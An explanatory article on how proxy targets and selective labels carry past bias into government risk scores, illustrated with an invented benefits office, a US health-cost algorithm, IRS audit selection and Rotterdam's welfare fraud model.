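# Proxy targets and historical bias in public-service algorithms

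## How a public-service risk score is built, and where past bias can enter

A public-service risk score is a number that a government body computes about a person from its records and uses in deciding whom to investigate, help or watch. Tax authorities, welfare offices, hospitals, police forces and child-protection agencies have all used such scores. More than 60 per cent of the US population lives in places where judges consult a risk score when deciding on release before trial, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025).

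Most scores come from a statistical model that analysts have fitted to past cases. Fitting finds the combinations of recorded facts that went with a chosen outcome, and the model then gives high scores to new people with similar combinations. The scores therefore depend heavily on which outcome the analysts choose. Public bodies seldom have a record of what they care about, such as real fraud or medical need, so they use something they have recorded, such as spending, arrests or staff decisions. Critics have accused several of these scores of carrying old inequalities into new decisions. Liu and colleagues note that whether officials would be any fairer without a score is a separate question.

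### From goal to decision in an invented benefits office

A hypothetical town office pays housing support to 2,000 people and has staff for 400 investigations a year. Its managers want to find fraud, meaning claimants who knowingly take money they have no right to. The office's database doesn't record fraud, because payment files don't show intent and most claimants have never been checked. The office does have records of 1,200 closed investigations from the past three years, each marked by a caseworker as "violation found" or "no violation".

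The office uses that tick as its target variable, the recorded quantity that the model will predict. Each person's value is their label. The tick is a proxy target because it stands in for a goal that the office cannot measure directly.

Next the analysts choose the model's inputs, called features, such as age, household size, earlier payment errors and neighbourhood. Then they fit the model. The textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2022) defines the ideal score as r(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x), the share of people with features x whose label Y is 1. So a score of 0.4 means that about 40 in 100 similar investigations ended in "violation found", though a busy caseworker could easily misread it as a 40 per cent chance of fraud.

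A threshold turns scores into flags. The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If managers think a missed fraud is four times as bad as a pointless investigation, flagging everyone above 0.2 minimizes the expected harm from mistakes. Our office more crudely flags the 400 highest scores, because it can pay for only that many investigations.

A caseworker then opens the flagged file and decides what to do. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, warns that staff may follow a computer's advice blindly or use it to avoid responsibility. But Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot that gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool recommending programmes for job-seekers, and the caseworkers largely ignored it. A bias in a score may therefore affect claimants fully or hardly at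 all, depending on how closely caseworkers follow the score, which the model's accuracy doesn't measure.

### The gap between the goal and the target

Social scientists worked with things they could not measure directly long before machine learning. They call such a thing, for example socioeconomic status or teacher effectiveness, a construct. Researchers infer it from what they can observe, and every such inference rests on assumptions. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) argues that many of the harms that researchers blame on unfair algorithms come from a mismatch between the construct and the data standing in for it. Arrests stand in for crimes, for example, and care costs for care needs, and people then forget that the data and the construct are different.

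Jacobs and Wallach borrow two checks from the social sciences, reliability and validity. A measure is reliable if measuring the same thing twice gives the same answer. Universal Credit, a British benefits system, failed that check when it totalled wages over a rolling month. Someone paid on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to have earned double, and lose benefit as a result. A measure is valid to the degree that it captures the construct it is meant to measure. One test of validity is to compare it with other measures of the same construct, but Jacobs and Wallach warn that two scores built on arrests will tend to agree with each other, and we learn little about crime from that agreement. Our office would likewise learn little about fraud by comparing this year's ticks with last year's.

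The goal also goes unrecorded because, once an agency has helped a family, nobody can see what would have happened without the help. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) therefore splits the work into a measurement step, which picks a stand-in for the goal, and a prediction step, which fits a model to the stand-in. Testing the model on cases held back from training checks only the prediction step. It can show that the model forecasts ticks well, but not whether ticks track fraud. AI researchers use the term specification gaming for behaviour that scores well on the stated objective but fails to achieve what the designer wanted.

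Data scientists often start from the data available when they choose a target. Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and health care and found them flexible about validity but often strict about accuracy. One would not go ahead with a model unless its AUC reached 0.7. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and guessing gives 0.5. Another wanted to predict complications of diabetes, found heart conditions hard to predict, and switched to kidney function, which was more closely related to the available biomarkers. That project was only meant to demonstrate a method, and interviews with fifteen people from two fields cannot show what happens in welfare offices. Still, the incentive to favour accuracy is easy to recognise, since accuracy, unlike validity, comes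 as a single number.

The choice of target can also favour some groups over others. In *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, submitted to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, Barocas and Selbst (2015) pointed out that an employer who wants software to find "good" employees must first define "good" as something measurable. Reasonable people will disagree about how to define it, and each definition can affect groups differently. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of punctuality. If immigrants are poorer on average and live further from work, a firm that defines a good employee as one who is rarely late will rate them lower, even when they do the job better.

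A proxy feature is an input that partly reveals a protected characteristic, a trait such as race, sex, age or disability on which the law forbids discrimination. Language skill, for example, partly reveals where someone was born. A proxy feature differs from a proxy target, although people call both "proxies". Barocas and Selbst cite Evolv, a company that predicted which workers would soon quit. Distance from home to work was among its best predictors, but Evolv dropped it because segregated housing ties distance to race. An analyst can fit a model after dropping a feature, but not without a target. An error in the target is also more serious than one in an input. Barocas and colleagues observe that a target error is guaranteed to bias the predictions relative to the goal, while an input error may not.

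### Five ways in for past bias

In their widely cited article *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, Barocas and Selbst (2014) argued that an algorithm can inherit the prejudice of earlier decision-makers, reflect biases common in society, or find old patterns of exclusion in the data and treat them as useful. Slightly finer distinctions are helpful for public-service scores.

- *A badly chosen target* departs from the goal in a way that falls unevenly on groups, even when staff record it perfectly. An office that took missed appointments as its sign of fraud would give carers and chronically ill people high scores however honest they were.
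- *Labels made by biased decisions* turn the prejudices of staff into training data. Zuiderveen Borgesius recounts how a British medical school in the 1980s built an admissions program from its own past choices and got one that discriminated against women and applicants with an immigrant background, as its selectors had.
- *Selective labels* exist only for people whom someone earlier chose to examine, so the data are silent about everyone else. One of the data scientists whom Guerdan and colleagues interviewed abandoned an accurate model for coeliac disease, an immune reaction to gluten, on realising that the patients with test results were ones who had already looked ill to a doctor.
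- *An accurate record of an unequal society* carries old injustice forward without any error in the label. If employers once shut a group out of steady jobs, and unsteady pay leads to more mistakes on benefit forms, a faultless count will show that group making more mistakes.
- *Feedback from the score's own decisions* begins when this year's flagged cases become next year's training data. The office finds violations where it looks, takes them as a reason to look there again, and gathers less and less evidence about everyone else.

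*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) writes a selective label as Y = Z × Y*, where Y is the recorded outcome, Y* is the true outcome, and Z is 1 if someone checked and 0 if nobody did. If nobody investigated a claimant, Y is 0 whatever the truth, so the 0 does not show that the claimant was honest. Matching people on their records may not fix this, because whoever chose the cases may have acted on information outside the file, such as a tip-off. This also makes later tests unreliable because, as D'Amour (2025) notes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, the evaluation data come from the same decision system that one hopes to improve.

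The fairness literature also commonly attributes bias to having too few examples from minority groups. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters by altering the training data in seven well-known datasets. They removed members of the disadvantaged group, changed some of that group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones, and varied how strongly the other features revealed group membership, then tested the models on unaltered data. Removing people did less harm than the literature had led the researchers to expect. Changing labels could do far more harm when the other features strongly revealed group membership.

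### What deleting race or sex does

Deleting race or sex from the inputs leaves all five sources of bias in place, because it does not change the target, the decisions behind the labels, the gaps in the labels, the unequal society or the feedback loop. The model may also still be able to infer the deleted information by combining many features that are each only weakly related to it. Suppose two equally large groups differ by a fifth of a standard deviation on each of 100 independent, normally distributed features. Guessing someone's group from one feature succeeds 54 per cent of the time, barely better than chance, but guessing from all 100 succeeds 84 per cent of the time.

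Deleting a protected characteristic from the data mainly addresses direct discrimination, which is treating someone worse because of that characteristic. It does less to address indirect discrimination, discussed in US law as disparate impact, in which a neutral rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage without adequate justification.

Dropping a feature other than race, such as district, can occasionally help, for reasons unrelated to race-blindness. Suppose two claimants each have one past violation, but inspectors check one claimant's district far more often. More checks uncover more violations, so the same record suggests less actual cheating in that district. A model trained to predict recorded violations will still give that claimant a higher score, because another violation is more likely to be recorded there. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) showed this effect in *Risk scores,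 label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, with neighbourhood as the feature and arrest as the label. They call the underlying problem label bias, a systematic error in the label as a measure of the goal.

They show that if, among people who are alike on all other features, a feature rises with the label but falls with the unrecorded goal, or the reverse, then leaving it out lowers the average squared error in predicting that goal. The proof assumes that the prediction is linear in that feature. Because the goal is unrecorded, an analyst cannot compute the sign of its correlation with the feature and has to argue for it.

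### Measuring unfairness between groups

Suppose we knew for certain which of the office's 2,000 claimants commit fraud, and the model gave only two scores, 0.4 to the people it flags and 0.1 to the rest.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, committing fraud | 40 | 120 |
| Flagged, honest | 60 | 180 |
| Not flagged, committing fraud | 90 | 70 |
| Not flagged, honest | 810 | 630 |
| All claimants | 1,000 | 1,000 |

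Y = 1 means fraud, Ŷ = 1 means a flag, R is the score and G is the group. The base rate, P(Y = 1), is 13 per cent in group A and 19 per cent in group B. The measures below follow the definitions in Barocas and colleagues, except for the false positive share, which comes from simple counting.

- The false positive rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0), is the share of honest people whom the office flags: 60/870, or 6.9 per cent, in A and 180/810, or 22.2 per cent, in B.
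- The false discovery rate, P(Y = 0 | Ŷ = 1), is the share of flagged people who are honest: 60/100 in A and 180/300 in B, so 60 per cent in both.
- The false positive share, P(Ŷ = 1 and Y = 0), counts wrongly flagged people against the whole group: 6 per cent in A and 18 per cent in B.
- Statistical parity requires equal flagging rates, P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B). Here the rates are 10 and 30 per cent, so it fails.
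- Calibration within groups requires P(Y = 1 | R = r, G = g) = r for every score r and group g. It holds: in both groups, 40 per cent of the people who score 0.4 commit fraud, and 10 per cent of those who score 0.1.

The office can truthfully say that a flag means the same thing in both groups, but honest members of group B can also rightly complain that they are three times as likely to face an investigation as honest members of group A. The same table supports both claims. When base rates differ, a calibrated score generally produces unequal error rates of this kind.

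Real offices don't know who actually committed fraud, so they compute these measures from their labels. If caseworkers are lenient with group A, they might record "no violation" for 20 of the 40 frauds they uncover there. The records would then list 80 of the 100 flagged people in group A as innocent, a false discovery rate of 80 per cent, compared with 60 per cent in group B. An auditor would conclude that the score is unfair to group A and might recommend investigating that group less.

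The false positive rate is even harder to obtain, because its denominator includes honest people whom the office never flagged and so never checked. The office would have to use some of its 400 investigations on randomly chosen claimants to estimate it.

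## Health care and tax audits in the United States: predicting the wrong quantity

Outsiders usually have to guess why a real score treats groups differently, because vendors and agencies don't disclose its target or training data. Two US cases are exceptions. A hospital let researchers compare a commercial score with its patients' medical records. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, gave researchers the results of audits on randomly chosen taxpayers, the kind of evidence the invented benefits office lacked. In both cases, the choice of target explains much of the gap between groups.

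### Extra care for the costliest patients

Many US health systems run care management programmes, which give patients with complex needs extra primary care appointments and dedicated nurses to coordinate their treatment. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial scoring tools to help choose who gets one. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

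In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one of the largest of these tools at an academic hospital. They had scores and records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White, all insured. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile. For patients above the 55th, it sent the family doctor some background data and a prompt to consider enrolment.

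The tool used each patient's insurance claims from the previous year, including diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not race. Its target was total medical spending the following year. The stated goal was to find people with complex health needs, so spending was a proxy target.

To check how well spending stood in for need, the researchers counted each patient's active chronic conditions. At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had 4.8 on average and White patients 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Earlier long-term studies suggest that the difference in blood sugar alone would mean a 30 per cent difference in death rates.

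Yet the score was well calibrated for cost, the quantity it was built to predict. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5 per cent of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The score could predict cost accurately and still understate Black patients' illness because the hospital's Black patients received less care than equally ill White patients. They cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had fewer operations and specialist visits, but more emergency visits and dialysis.

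Obermeyer and colleagues point to several likely causes, such as distance from clinics, jobs and childcare that make appointments hard to keep, mistrust of doctors, and doctors' prejudices. They did not measure how much each contributes. In any case, the bills were correct, and the label bias came from using them to measure illness.

### How a score can be right about cost and wrong about need

In a hypothetical example, 200 patients are split equally between group A and group B. The groups are equally ill. In each, 20 people have one chronic condition, 20 have two, and so on up to five. Group A receives $2,000 of care a year for each condition. Group B lives further from clinics and receives $1,500. A score predicts everyone's cost perfectly, and a programme enrols everyone with a predicted cost of $6,000 or more.

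| Chronic conditions | Cost in group A | Cost in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,000 | $1,500 |
| 2 | $4,000 | $3,000 |
| 3 | $6,000 (enrolled) | $4,500 |
| 4 | $8,000 (enrolled) | $6,000 (enrolled) |
| 5 | $10,000 (enrolled) | $7,500 (enrolled) |

The score R is calibrated on cost C, because E[C | R = r, G = g] = r for each group g. But the expected number of conditions H is E[H | R = r, G = g] = r/k, where k is the spending per condition, which differs between the groups. At a score of 6,000, patients have on average three conditions in group A and four in group B.

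The programme enrols 60 people from group A and 40 from group B. If it ranked people by illness, its 100 places would go to the 80 people with four or five conditions and to 20 of the 40 people with three. If a lottery decided those last 20 places, each group would get about half of the programme's places. A more accurate cost model can't correct the 60–40 split, because the model in this example already predicts cost without error. Hiding group membership from the model can't correct it either.

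### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues first used a simulation to estimate the size of the disparity. They replaced White patients above the enrolment threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. At the 97th percentile, this raised the Black share of those automatically put forward from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The swaps relied on patients' actual health in the year that the score was meant to predict, which nobody knows in advance. The 46.5 per cent therefore measures the disparity and doesn't predict what a better score would achieve.

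A second experiment comes closer to that. The researchers trained three new models on the same patients, changing only the label. One predicted total cost, one avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one the number of chronic conditions that flared up. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Label | Black share of these patients | Their share of all costs | Their share of avoidable costs | Their share of active chronic conditions |
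|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

The Black share nearly doubles from the first row to the last, even though an analyst could defend any of these labels and all three models predicted one another's outcomes reasonably well. Obermeyer and colleagues call the problem label choice bias, meaning the difference between an ideal prediction of the goal and the prediction of a model trained on a recorded proxy.

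After the researchers took their results to the algorithm's manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell by 84 per cent to 7,758. An article from Chicago Booth, the business school where one of the researchers worked, gives the figure as 86 per cent.

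### Cost as a legitimate goal

In October 2019, two New York regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose Optum division sells the tool as Impact Pro. They told the company to show that the tool did not discriminate or stop using it, according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019). In the letter, which Fierce Healthcare quoted in *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*, the regulators called the results unlawful in New York, whether intended or not.

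UnitedHealth replied that its cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". That is a complete answer for some uses, such as setting next year's premiums, where an insurer needs to predict cost itself. Obermeyer and colleagues grant that predicting cost was reasonable even for the care programme, because saving money is part of the programme's purpose.

A care-management programme can save only the costs it prevents, and total spending includes costs it cannot prevent, such as planned operations. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, care management works mainly by preventing the sudden deteriorations that put people in hospital, and it increases spending on primary care. An insurer that cared only about money would therefore have had good reason to predict avoidable costs rather than total costs. The patients ranked highest by the avoidable-cost model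 accounted for more of the avoidable costs than those ranked highest by the total-cost model, and more of them were Black.

Avoidable cost is also a proxy, since some emergencies happen whatever the nurses do. An insurer might object that enrolling people who now receive little care could raise its costs. That position is coherent, but it amounts to saving money on people because they are undertreated. The insurer would have to defend it on those terms, including under US rules against discrimination in health care.

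UnitedHealth's other defence was that the score is "just one of many data elements", in the words of a Fierce Healthcare report that the AI Incident Database reproduces. Doctors did make the final decision on most enrolments. If they had been correcting the score, the programme's patients would have differed from a random draw of people with the same scores. Obermeyer and colleagues found that 19.2 per cent of enrolled patients were Black, against 18.3 per cent in such a draw, a difference that chance could easily produce. Choosing the people with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level would have raised the Black share of patients to 26.9 per cent.

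In 2019 the researchers were working unpaid with the manufacturer on a better target for a future version. There seems to be no public account of whether that version reached hospitals or whether hospitals changed how they used the score. Milliman, which sells risk models called MARA, tested them for racial bias with similar measures. Its models leave out prior cost as an input, partly so that wasteful treatment doesn't inflate a patient's score, but a model without that input can still be trained to predict cost.

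More recent work has tried to catch bad labels before anyone deploys a model. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tested a tool called AEquity on the three labels that Obermeyer and colleagues had compared. The test used 1,024 patient records, about 3 per cent of those available, with equal numbers of Black and White patients. The study reports that this sample was enough to identify the least biased label. A hospital could run such a check cheaply, but only on outcomes it already records.

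### Whether tax is missing, or how much

The IRS has used statistical models to help choose audits since the 1970s. Historically these were classifiers, which predict whether a taxpayer has misreported. The agency also audits a random sample of tax returns almost line by line for research. In *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022) used about 72,000 of these audits to test what happens when a model predicts how much tax is missing instead of whether any is missing.

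Ranking the same people by the two targets can produce opposite orders. Suppose one return has a 90 per cent chance of a $500 error and another has a 30 per cent chance of a $20,000 error. A model that predicts whether there is an error ranks the first return higher, while one that predicts the missing amount ranks the second higher, because its expected error is $6,000, compared with $450 for the first.

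Black and colleagues let each model select 0.644 per cent of taxpayers for audit, the average audit rate for 2010 to 2014. They counted errors above $200 as significant. Linear discriminant analysis is a simple method that approximates what the IRS used historically, while a random forest is more flexible and averages many decision trees. The last row shows what an auditor who knew in advance what every audit would find would collect.

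| Model | Target | Tax found | Audits with no significant error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant analysis | Whether tax is missing | $6.07 billion | 12.8% |
| Random forest | Whether tax is missing | $3.05 billion | 3.5% |
| Random forest | How much is missing | $10.22 billion | 23.3% |
| Perfect knowledge | How much is missing | $29.40 billion | 0% |

The random forest classifier did its own task very well, and only 3.5 per cent of its audits found nothing. It did so by concentrating on people with low to middle incomes, whose errors are easier to predict, and it audited nobody in the top fifth of incomes. When Black and colleagues trained the same kind of model to predict dollar amounts, audit rates rose almost steadily with income, and the audits found more than three times as much unpaid tax. In the random audits, the share of people with errors and the size of those errors were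 also greatest among the highest earners. If anything, these results understate the pattern, because even random audits miss some evasion by high earners.

Nearly a quarter of the audits under the new target found no significant error, so more people would go through a stressful process for nothing. The new target still did far better than the standard fairness techniques. When Black and colleagues constrained the classifier to give people with errors the same chance of an audit at every income level, its audits found $0.69 billion in tax, down from $3.05 billion.

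### Race and the earned income tax credit

Income does not account for all of the inequality in audits. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, studied about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and 780,000 audits. The IRS doesn't record race, so they had to estimate it from each taxpayer's first name F, surname S and neighbourhood N. With B = 1 for a Black taxpayer, Bayes' rule gives

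P(B = 1 | F, S, N) ∝ P(F | B = 1) × P(S | B = 1) × P(N | B = 1) × P(B = 1).

The formula assumes that, among people of the same race, names and neighbourhoods are unrelated. This is probably not exactly true, but estimates based on neighbourhood alone, which don't need the assumption, gave similar results.

These probabilities give two estimates of the audit gap. The first averages audit rates, weighting each taxpayer by the probability of being Black, and is too low if Black taxpayers face more audits than others with the same probability. The second fits a straight line relating audit rates to that probability, and is too high if, within each race, people with typically Black names and neighbourhoods face more audits. Elzayn and colleagues matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records, which list race, and found both patterns, so the true gap should lie between the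 two estimates.

The IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, a gap of 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points when the overall audit rate was 0.54 per cent. The version that Elzayn and colleagues published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025 gives the same range.

Much of the gap involves the earned income tax credit (EITC), a payment to low- and middle-income workers that rises with the number of children they support. The IRS audits people who claim it more than four times as often as people who don't, and Black taxpayers are more likely to claim it. Together, these facts explain only about a fifth of the gap in the researchers' preferred breakdown. About 70 per cent arises because the IRS audits Black claimants more often than other claimants, though other methods put this share between 32 and 83 per cent. The process that selects claimants for audit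 is largely automatic and doesn't use race. Black claimants faced higher audit rates than other claimants who had underpaid by similar amounts, so larger underpayments alone don't explain the difference.

Elzayn and colleagues then compared two targets. The first was overclaimed credits, which the main IRS programme for auditing EITC claimants looks for, and the second was total underpayment, which also includes tax unpaid because of hidden income. Using the random audits, they simulated selecting 1.45 per cent of claimants, the actual audit rate, under each target, once with a random forest's predictions and once with the true amounts.

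| Basis for selecting EITC claimants | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| True overclaimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Predicted total missing tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| True total missing tax | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The IRS keeps its model confidential, but the model in the second row comes close to reproducing its results. Switching the target to all missing tax reverses the gap.

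The reversal happens because the two targets pick out different kinds of error. The EITC paid at most $6,143 in 2014, but there is no limit on how much income someone can hide, and some people with thriving businesses report so little that they appear to qualify for the credit. Few of these people are Black. Black claimants are more likely to claim a child who doesn't meet the rules, with an error rate of 26.6 per cent against 16.3 per cent for others. Elzayn and colleagues suggest that family structure is part of the reason, because someone who helps to raise an unmarried partner's child generally can't claim that child.

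Part of the gap therefore accurately reflects who overclaims credits. Prediction errors appear to add to it, since the gap is wider with predicted overclaims than with true ones. One possible source of these errors is the birth certificates that the IRS uses to check family ties. They lack the father's details for 53.6 per cent of Black claimants with children, compared with 36.9 per cent of others, which makes it harder to confirm a Black father's claim.

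Elzayn and colleagues also compared predicting whether money is missing with predicting how much. This choice had mattered a great deal for income groups, but it had no consistent effect for race. Predicting only whether an error exceeded $100 moved audits towards Black claimants when the target was total missing tax, and away from them when it was overclaimed credits. An agency would therefore have to test each change of target on each group it is concerned about.

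### What a better target would cost the tax agency

The IRS has reasons to focus on credits. It improperly paid out 24 per cent of EITC money in 2020 and 32 per cent in 2022, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Efforts to Address Equity and Efficiency in EITC Audits*, which adds that many of the improper claims are honest mistakes. The focus dates from a 1997 deal in which the Clinton administration accepted stricter enforcement to save the credit's funding. But Congress does not require the IRS to put overclaimed credits ahead of other missing tax.

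Credit audits are also cheap, because the IRS does most of them by post. Elzayn and colleagues put the average cost of auditing an EITC return at $23.09 without substantial business income and $369.70 with it. Under the broader target, returns with substantial business income would rise from 3 to 93 per cent of EITC audits, and the total cost would rise almost tenfold. The extra tax found would more than cover this, but the IRS would first need enough staff to do the audits.

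When the budget is tight, the cost of audits can cancel out the benefit of a better target. Black and colleagues set a budget of $125 million instead of a fixed number of audits, and chose the returns with the highest expected yield per dollar spent. Nearly all the audits were then of lower-income people, even with the model that predicted missing dollars.

Postal audits are cheap partly because the IRS generally disallows the credit and closes the case if a taxpayer doesn't answer its letter. Black and colleagues cite a study of postal EITC audits in which up to 75 per cent ended in a finding against the taxpayer because the letter was undeliverable, the taxpayer didn't reply, or the reply was inadequate. Some of those people were probably entitled to the credit, so the yield from these audits is a doubtful measure of tax owed. Elzayn and colleagues note that Black taxpayers are less likely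 to respond.

They suggest that the IRS could lower the cost of the broader target by checking more business deductions by mail, and report that the agency has said it will study the idea. Since the IRS does not publish the details of its selection models, outsiders might not learn of a change of target until researchers next get access to its records.

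## Rotterdam's welfare fraud score: learning from past investigations

Unlike the US tax researchers, who could use audits of randomly chosen people, the Dutch city of Rotterdam trained its welfare fraud score on people it had investigated for a mixture of reasons. From 2017 to 2021, the city used the score to help choose which of its roughly 30,000 benefit recipients to check. Outsiders know an unusual amount about the score because Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, asked dozens of cities for their models, and only Rotterdam handed over everything needed to run one.

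### The model and its label

The consultancy Accenture helped build the first version of the model. The city's own data scientists took over in 2018 and retrained it every year. The version that Lighthouse Reports examined dates from 2020 and 2021 and used 315 inputs, including age, sex, district, financial problems and about 20 measures related to language. *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), an article by Lighthouse Reports and *WIRED* republished by the Pulitzer Center, reports that 54 of the inputs were caseworkers' personal judgements. One was a comment field, which the model coded as 1 if the caseworker had written anything and 0 if not, so "shows desire to achieve results" had the same effect as "shows no desire to achieve results".

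The model was a gradient boosting machine, which adds up the results of many small decision trees. Each tree sorts people into groups with up to nine yes-or-no questions and gives everyone in the same group the same value. The trees are built one at a time, each correcting some of the errors left by the earlier ones, and Rotterdam's model had 500. The risk score is the total of a person's values from all the trees, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Because a tree can use different questions for men and women, the same fact may raise one person's score and lower another's.

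The city ranked all recipients and sent the top tenth for investigation. In practice it usually checked 1,000 to 1,500 people a year and skipped some it had checked recently. A check might involve showing bank statements or a home visit in which inspectors counted toothbrushes. Small errors led to benefit cuts and large repayment demands, and some people lost their benefit altogether.

The training data labeled each person "fraud" or "no fraud" based on an earlier investigation, but "fraud" included honest mistakes. Dutch law requires welfare recipients to report changes in their household or finances, and Rotterdam says that many don't understand the procedure. The label therefore recorded whether an investigator had found a broken rule, whatever the reason.

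Whether that was a poor proxy depends on what the city wanted to find. In Gemeente Rotterdam's *Privacywaakhond tikt Rotterdam op de vingers* (2023), a letter to the city council, the municipal executive insisted that these checks, which it calls re-examinations, are not fraud investigations and mostly turn up errors that need correcting. A separate team investigates suspected fraud, without an algorithm. If the goal was to find incorrect payments of any kind, the label fits fairly well. But according to Rekenkamer Rotterdam's *gekleurde technologie*, a 2021 report by the city's audit office, the city had named the project "analytics uitkeringsfraude", or welfare fraud analytics. A score that treats mistakes as fraud makes poor Dutch look like a sign of dishonesty, when someone who misreads a Dutch form needs help with it.

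### Labels for investigated people only

The training data covered 12,707 people, all of whom the city had already investigated, so the labels were selective. Gemeente.nu, a Dutch trade site, suggested that the city should have used data on all its recipients, but recipients outside this group had no labels to learn from.

Accounts differ on how people got into the training data. Lighthouse Reports lists random selection, anonymous tips and themed checks, such as one on all young men on welfare in a particular neighbourhood. The city named random selection, themed checks and the risk model. If people selected by the model were added to the data, each year's version learned partly from cases that an earlier version had chosen.

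About half of the training cases carried the label "fraud". When the city investigated people at random, it found violations in only about 21 per cent of cases. To see what such a gap does to a score, write Y*, Z and X, as before, for the true outcome, whether anyone checked, and the recorded features. The city wants to know P(Y* = 1 | X), but its data can only reveal P(Y* = 1 | X, Z = 1). Bayes' rule connects the two most simply in odds, meaning the chance of a violation divided by the chance of none:

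odds(Y* = 1 | X, Z = 1) = odds(Y* = 1 | X) × P(Z = 1 | X, Y* = 1) / P(Z = 1 | X, Y* = 0).

The fraction at the end is the chance that the city investigates a rule-breaker divided by the chance that it investigates a rule-abiding person who looks the same on file. It equals 1 when selection is random. In Rotterdam, the overall odds of rule-breaking rose from 21:79 in the random sample to about 50:50 in the training data, nearly a fourfold increase. This would make the scores too high, but the ranking would stay the same if the fraction were the same for everyone. The ranking goes wrong when the fraction is larger for some groups than for others.

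The training data also included very few young people. Those under 27 make up about 7 per cent of Rotterdam's recipients, so a representative set of this size would include about 880 of them. This one included 52, although age was by far the most important input. Even if the city had drawn those 52 at random, a violation rate of 50 per cent among them would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, compared with about 3 points for 880 people. The city declined to explain in detail how it selected the people in its training data. The 52 cases can't account for the whole effect of age, however, because scores fell steadily with age, even among older recipients.

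### How tips could make women look risky

Lighthouse Reports describes a hypothetical case in which tips distort the data, which can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose a city has 10,000 women and 10,000 men on benefits, and 20 per cent of each group have broken a rule. Half of the investigations that follow an anonymous tip find a violation. Themed checks find one in 20 per cent of cases, the same rate as random checks would. The city investigates 1,000 people of each sex, but neighbours report women more often.

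| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated after a tip | 700 | 200 |
| Violations found after a tip | 350 | 100 |
| Investigated in a themed check | 300 | 800 |
| Violations found in a themed check | 60 | 160 |
| Violations among all 1,000 investigated | 410 (41%) | 260 (26%) |

A model trained on these 2,000 cases will give women higher scores, although women break the rules no more often than men. The fraction in the formula is 2.8 for women and 1.4 for men. The model can make this error even if no investigator is prejudiced and every label is correct. Testing it on cases held back from training won't expose the error, because 41 per cent of the women in those cases will also have violations.

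Tips in Rotterdam do seem to uncover violations more often than routine checks. Gemeente Rotterdam's *Beantwoording technische vragen commissie WIOSSAN*, a set of answers to councillors, gives figures for 2022, after the city had stopped using the model. Investigators confirmed a violation in 81 of 279 reports from residents (29 per cent) and in 47 per cent of reports from colleagues and other agencies, compared with 13.8 per cent of re-examinations. The answers don't break these figures down by sex, so they support only half of the example.

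### Ways of handling selective labels

Without any assumption about how the city picked its cases, the data allow only very wide bounds. In the invented city, 410 women are known to have broken a rule and 9,000 are unchecked, so the true rate among women could be from 4.1 to 94.1 per cent. For men the range is 2.6 to 92.6 per cent, so nobody could tell which group breaks the rules more often. Bounds can still help in comparing algorithms. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* shows that, under certain measures of accuracy and fairness, an analyst can sometimes construct an algorithm that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair than the current one, whatever the missing labels are.

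Inverse-probability weighting gives a single estimate but needs a strong assumption. It weights each investigated person by how rarely the city investigates similar people, so someone from a group with a one-in-ten chance of a check counts as ten people. Re-weighting, which Amsterdam also tried on its welfare model, works here only if people with the same file are equally likely to be checked whether or not they have broken a rule. That assumption fails when tips prompt investigations. In the invented city, every investigated woman would count as ten women, so the estimate for women would still be 41 per cent.

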